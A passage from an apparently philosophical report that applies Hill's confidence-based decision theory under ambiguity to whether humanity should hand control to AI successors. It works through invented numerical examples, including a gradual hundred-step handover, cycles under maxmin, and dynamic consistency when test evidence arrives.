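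Hill's rule does not require the threshold to fall to zero for the widest set, so someone could try to remove the sceptical priors there too. For the test of AI systems, this would take a threshold of about 0.196. In an example about a financial crisis, Hill uses thresholds of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001 for low, medium and high confidence. The sceptic gave the pass a probability of 0.098, which meets all three. Hill also proves that, of two people who start with the same preferences, the one with the higher thresholds is less averse to ambiguity after learning. Raising the threshold for the widest set is therefore a way of being bold, much like choosing a bolder cautiousness function.

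The rule can demote a fringe prior without removing it. Suppose an assessor ranks the priors by evidence and puts the sceptic's second, so the second set runs from 0.01 to 0.8. Let the threshold be 0.2 for that set and 0.05 for the outermost one. After the pass, the sceptic's prior drops out of the second set, whose lowest member is now about 0.61, but stays in the outermost set at 0.09. If the earlier programme to protect AI welfare is judged by the second set, its lowest expected utility rises from about 56 to 60.9, and the person adopts it. Handover is still judged by the outermost set, where its lowest expected utility is 9.

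Surprising evidence can have the opposite effect. Hill imagines a decision maker who assumes that each patient's result in a drug trial is independent of the others, and then sees 10,000 results that alternate perfectly between success and failure. If she is a Bayesian who gave no probability to any other kind of process, she must still put the chance of success for the next patient at one half. If her ranking includes other processes in a wider set, Hill's rule lets her abandon independence and expect the pattern to continue.

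The sceptic about AI successors could benefit in the same way. Suppose neuroscientists confirm a striking prediction of the biological theory. The best-estimate prior gave this prediction a probability of 0.02, and no prior in the middle set gave it more than 0.04. If the threshold for both sets is 0.05, the person drops them and bases every decision on what remains of the outermost set. The sceptic's prior, which used to matter only when the stakes were very high, then also governs the person's dollar bets.

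## What counts as one decision?

So far this report has treated Handover as a single choice, but a society could give up control gradually, letting AI systems run one part of its affairs after another. If each part is small, each may count as a low-stakes decision. A person who follows Hill's rule could then use a fairly narrow set of priors every time and accept, part by part, the Handover she refused as a single choice. Applying the rule to a gradual handover extends Hill's work, and the figures are again invented.

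### A hundred small steps

Suppose Handover takes place in 100 steps, each of which permanently transfers 1 per cent of the future to the successors. Each share is worth 0.6 under human control. Under the successors, it is worth 1 if they are valuable and 0 if they are not. The same successors receive every share, so the transferred shares are either all valuable or all worthless. Nobody learns anything between steps.

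Suppose also that the person measures stakes as possible losses from the status quo, and uses the outermost set only when she could lose more than 40. A single step could lose her at most 0.6, so she uses the middle set, which runs from 0.65 to 0.95. Under the lowest prior in that set, the share is worth 0.65 with the successors, a gain of 0.05, so she takes the step. The same reasoning leads her to take every later step. She would have refused Handover as a single choice, because the possible loss of 60 would have made her use the outermost set.

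Hill's 2016 paper describes a similar case, in which someone might prefer spending $10 on an uncertain bet to keeping her current portfolio, whatever it contains, yet have no preference between keeping it and spending $10,000 on 1,000 such bets. Evidence that justifies a small bet may not justify a large one. If nine of 15 draws from an urn are black, a statistical test at the 10 per cent level rejects the hypothesis that only 40 per cent of the balls are black, but one at the 5 per cent level does not. Hill therefore weakens transitivity, the requirement that anyone who prefers B to A and C to B must also prefer C to A. This lets her withhold a preference about the 1,000 bets taken together, but she could still buy them one at a time.

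Nau's theory of weighted probabilities guarantees transitivity along such a chain only if she shrinks the stakes in proportion to the chain's length, as Armendt explains in *Pragmatic Interests and Imprecise Belief*. So from 100 accepted steps she can infer only that she should transfer a hundredth of the future, which she had already accepted at the first step.

She could instead go back to Hill's original measure of stakes and ask how bad the whole future could be after each step. After k steps, the worst outcome is 60 − 0.6k. If p is the lowest prior in the set she uses, the lowest expected utility is

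0.6 × (100 − k) + k × p.

After 66 steps, the worst outcome is 20.4, so she still uses the middle set, and the result is worth 63.3. Step 67 would lower the worst outcome to 19.8. She would then use the outermost set, and the result would be worth about 20.5, so she stops after step 66. Dividing the choice into steps no longer makes a difference, because an offer to transfer 66 per cent of the future at once would also be worth 63.3.

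But she has given away two thirds of the future, and the reason she stops is odd. The 67th share is worth only 0.6 to her, yet transferring it would lower her valuation by almost 43, because she would then apply the sceptic's 0.01 to the 66 shares she has already transferred. A continuous ranking avoids this jump. If the lower bound falls linearly from 0.8 when the worst outcome is 60 to 0.01 when it is 0, her best choice is to stop after 13 steps, at a value of about 61.3. How much she may hand over depends heavily on the shape of her cautiousness function.

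She would also stop at step 66 if she measured from the status quo and always counted losses from the original 60. Someone would then have to decide when the process began. If society had taken 20 steps before anyone thought to ask, and she counted from that day, she could take 66 more.

Looking ahead also helps, as it did with Elga's two bets. Suppose she still measures losses from her current position but predicts her own later choices. With 66 steps left, she knows she will take them all, because together they can lose only 39.6. With 67 left, taking one more would therefore lead to full Handover and a possible loss of 40.2, so she uses the outermost set and refuses. She can safely take the first 33 steps because she knows she will stop after them.

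| How she judges the steps | Steps she takes | Lowest expected utility, using the set that the final worst outcome calls for |
|---|---|---|
| By each step's own possible loss | 100 | 1 |
| The same, but predicting her later choices | 33 | 61.65 |
| By the worst whole future so far | 66 | 63.3 |
| All 100 as one yes-or-no choice | 0 | 60 |

She would do better by her own standards if she could bind herself to stop at 66. Otherwise, she has to stop at 33 because she can't rely on herself to stop later. Foresight helps only if one person or authority controls the whole series. If 100 firms each control one share, each firm's own step risks only 0.6, and none can stop the others.

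Taking small steps isn't always a way to evade caution, though. Hill gives an example of two people who could insure each other. One of them will have 1,125 if an event happens and 375 if it doesn't, and a swap would give her 750 for certain. Given her aversion to risk, she would gain from the swap under any prior that puts the event's probability at 0.75 or less. But a swap this large requires her to consider priors up to 0.875, so she refuses. By the same formula, a swap a fifth as large would require her to consider priors only up to 0.575, so she would accept it.

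Hill suggests this might help explain why the public resists large reforms that most economists favour, and why smaller reforms in the same direction might succeed. He also proves that in some markets no finite number of acceptable trades leads to an efficient result. Dividing a choice is easier to defend when each step reduces exposure to an uncertain event, as the woman's small swaps do, than when each step increases it, as Handover does for humanity.

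### Should both options use the same set?

Hill's 2013 model assigns stakes to each option separately, so it can use different sets of priors to evaluate human control and Handover. This made no difference while human control was worth 60 under every prior, but it can matter when its value is uncertain.

Suppose human control is worth 70 if humanity avoids a serious setback and 30 if it does not. The lowest probability of avoiding the setback is 0.75 in the middle set and 0.1 in the outermost set. Suppose also that the outermost set's lowest probability of valuable successors is 0.4 instead of 0.01. The worst outcome of human control is worth 30, so she judges human control by the middle set and values it at 60. She judges Handover by the outermost set and values it at 40, so she keeps human control.

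Hill's 2016 model assigns stakes to the choice as a whole, so she must use the same set for both options. If the worse of the two worst outcomes determines the stakes, that is the outermost set, which lowers the value of human control to 34, and she chooses Handover. When each option has its own stakes, fringe doubts about successors still count against Handover, but fringe doubts about human prospects no longer count against human control. That may be a reasonable response to Handover's worse possible outcome, but it gives human control an advantage that comes from how stakes are measured, not from any prior.

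Using one set for both options seems fairer, but under maxmin it can produce a cycle. In Hill's example, option A pays 500 for certain. Option B pays 4,100 if an event happens and loses 2,000 if it doesn't. Option C pays 1,000 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A choice that involves B uses priors from 0.4 to 0.8 because B could lose money. A choice between A and C uses the single prior of 0.6.

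| Choice | Lowest expected values | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 500 and 440 | A |
| B or C | 440 and 400 | B |
| A or C | 500 and 600 | C |

She prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so she has no best option. This happens because she values C at 400 in one comparison and at 600 in another. Hill proves that a person who wants a complete and transitive ranking must in effect assign stakes to each option. The unanimity rule avoids cycles even when stakes are assigned to the choice rather than to each option, but it leaves some pairs of options unranked.

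Hill also mentions measuring stakes by the worst outcome of any option on the menu. Under this measure, Handover could affect choices even when nobody wants it. The earlier programme to protect the welfare of AI systems beats human control without the programme, by 61.2 to 60, when these are the only options. Adding Handover, whose worst outcome is 0, means that every option is evaluated with the outermost set. The programme is then worth about 56, human control without it 60 and Handover 1, so the decision-maker switches from the programme to human control without it. Whoever decides which options belong to the same decision can therefore change the result without changing anyone's beliefs.

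### When human control is risky too

Now suppose that human control is worth 75 if humanity avoids collapse and 0 if it does not. With a best estimate of 0.8 for avoiding collapse, human control still has an expected utility of 60. Since both options now have a worst outcome of 0, she judges both by the outermost set, whichever way she assigns stakes.

Suppose the outermost set lets the probability of avoiding collapse vary independently of the probability of valuable successors, and the lowest probability of valuable successors is still 0.01. If the lowest probability of avoiding collapse is 0.02, human control is worth 1.5 and beats Handover, which is worth 1. If it is 0.01, human control is worth 0.75 and loses. The choice then depends on two fringe priors, as it did on the original committee.

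The lowest values for the two options may come from people who disagree sharply. Suppose one committee member gives valuable successors a probability of 0.01 and avoiding collapse 0.95, and so values Handover at 1 and human control at about 71. Another reverses the two probabilities, which puts Handover at 95 and human control at 0.75. Maxmin compares the 1 from the first member with the 0.75 from the second and selects Handover. The margin of 0.25 doesn't reflect either member's view, since each thinks one option is far better than the other.

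In this example, human control wins only if the lowest probability of valuable successors is less than three quarters of the lowest probability of avoiding collapse. If both ranges run from 0.65 to 0.95, Handover wins by 65 to 48.75. Widening both ranges equally doesn't help human control, because Handover wins whenever the two lower bounds are equal. A defender of human control must argue that doubts about successors should widen faster than doubts about humanity. Humanity's long record of survival somewhat supports this argument, but it is weaker evidence about new dangers.

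With risk on both sides, the hundred-step process also no longer has a stopping point partway through. The worst future has a value of 0 before the first step and after every step, so she uses the outermost set throughout. If the lowest probability of avoiding collapse is 0.02, each transfer lowers her valuation by 0.005 and she takes no steps. If it is 0.01, each transfer raises her valuation by 0.0025 and she takes all 100.

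### Plans made before the evidence arrives

A person who expects new evidence can plan what to do after each possible result. Critics of rules like maxmin object that she may later abandon her plan even though nothing unexpected has happened. Hill's *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity* (2020) identifies two principles behind this objection. Dynamic consistency requires her plan for a situation to match what she would prefer once she was in it. Consequentialism requires her to ignore possibilities that are no longer open. The usual argument is that these principles together rule out departures from expected utility, and Hill names Al-Najjar and Weinstein among those who have used it against models of ambiguity. *Dynamic Decision Making under Ambiguity* (2021), which reports an economic experiment, also starts from the view that anyone who isn't neutral towards ambiguity must relax one of the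 two principles.

The problem can arise for Handover once human control is risky. Suppose the person follows maxmin with one fixed set and knows that the overall probability of avoiding collapse is exactly 0.8. AI systems are about to take a test, with an even chance of passing. If they pass, their successors have a 0.55 probability of being valuable. She doesn't know how the test result is related to humanity's chance of avoiding collapse. That chance could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1 after a pass, as long as the probabilities after a pass and after a fail average 0.8.

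Before the test, keeping human control whatever happens is worth 60. Handing over only after a pass is worth

0.5 × 55 + 0.5 × 45 = 50,

where 45 is the lowest value of human control after a fail. She therefore plans to keep control. If the systems pass, however, human control could be worth as little as 45, while Handover is worth 55, so she abandons her plan.

She may even prefer not to see the test result. If she sees it and expects to hand over after a pass, she values her prospects at 50, compared with 60 if she never looks. This seems a serious fault in a rule for deciding about AI successors, because it can make a cautious person avoid free evidence. The fault depends on human control being risky. If human control is worth 60 for certain and she updates each prior in the usual way, then before the test she favors a plan to hand over after a pass over keeping control exactly when she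 would favor handing over once she has seen a pass.

Hill replies that dynamic consistency should apply only to the situations a person plans for. His example is an investor waiting for the results of a drug trial. A theorist may assume that the company will report only whether the drug performed badly, but the investor may think it could publish full results or nothing. If so, the theorist has compared her later choice with a plan she never made. The person considering Handover could say the same if she wasn't sure that the laboratory would announce just a pass or a fail.

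Hill argues that if she is sure, dynamic consistency restricts the beliefs she can start with. Her set of priors must be rectangular, a condition he takes from Epstein and Schneider. A rectangular set combines every prior about which result will occur with every prior about what would follow from each result. If she allows a 0.6 probability of avoiding collapse after a pass, and allows the same probability after a fail, she must allow both together. Human control is then worth only 45 from the start. She plans to hand over after a pass, which is worth 50, and sticks to that plan.

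This makes her consistent, but she has given up the well-supported overall figure of 0.8. She could instead narrow her set so that the probability of avoiding collapse is 0.8 after either result. Human control would then be worth 60 before and after the test, and she would keep it. Both sets satisfy Hill's condition, but only the first leads to Handover after a pass.

Hill argues that a consistent person refuses free evidence only if accepting it would mean losing other evidence. Suppose the investor already expects to learn whether the drug gave a regular performance, and someone offers to tell her whether it performed badly. She never does worse by accepting the new report if it adds to what she would have learned, but she may reasonably refuse it if it replaces the report she expected. She should judge the offer by the beliefs she would hold after accepting it but before learning the result,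 which may differ from those she would hold after refusing.

Hill compares this to buying property insurance, which can change the probability of damage because it might make an owner less careful. The comparison is not fully convincing for Handover, because agreeing to look at a test result doesn't change humanity's chance of avoiding collapse. Hill's better argument is that by choosing to learn, a person finds out something about what she will later believe, and her present beliefs should fit with this. Even so, someone who knew the overall figure of 0.8 might wonder why agreeing to look should change her beliefs about collapse.

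Consistency may be harder still for a group. *On dynamic consistency in ambiguous games* (Ellis, 2018) considers players who at first differ only in their tastes, and who then each privately learn something about themselves. If every player satisfies both principles with respect to what she learns, the players act as if they were maximising expected utility given their uncertainty about one another. A society whose members shared a credal set but received different evidence might face a similar difficulty.

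Hill's reply concerns evidence, so it does not solve the problem of the hundred steps, in which nobody learns anything. That conflict arises because the person measures a smaller loss each time she divides the choice. Making her credal set rectangular does not change how she measures the loss. If human control is worth 60 for certain and she judges every step by the worst whole future, she plans to take 66 steps and still wants to stop after taking them.
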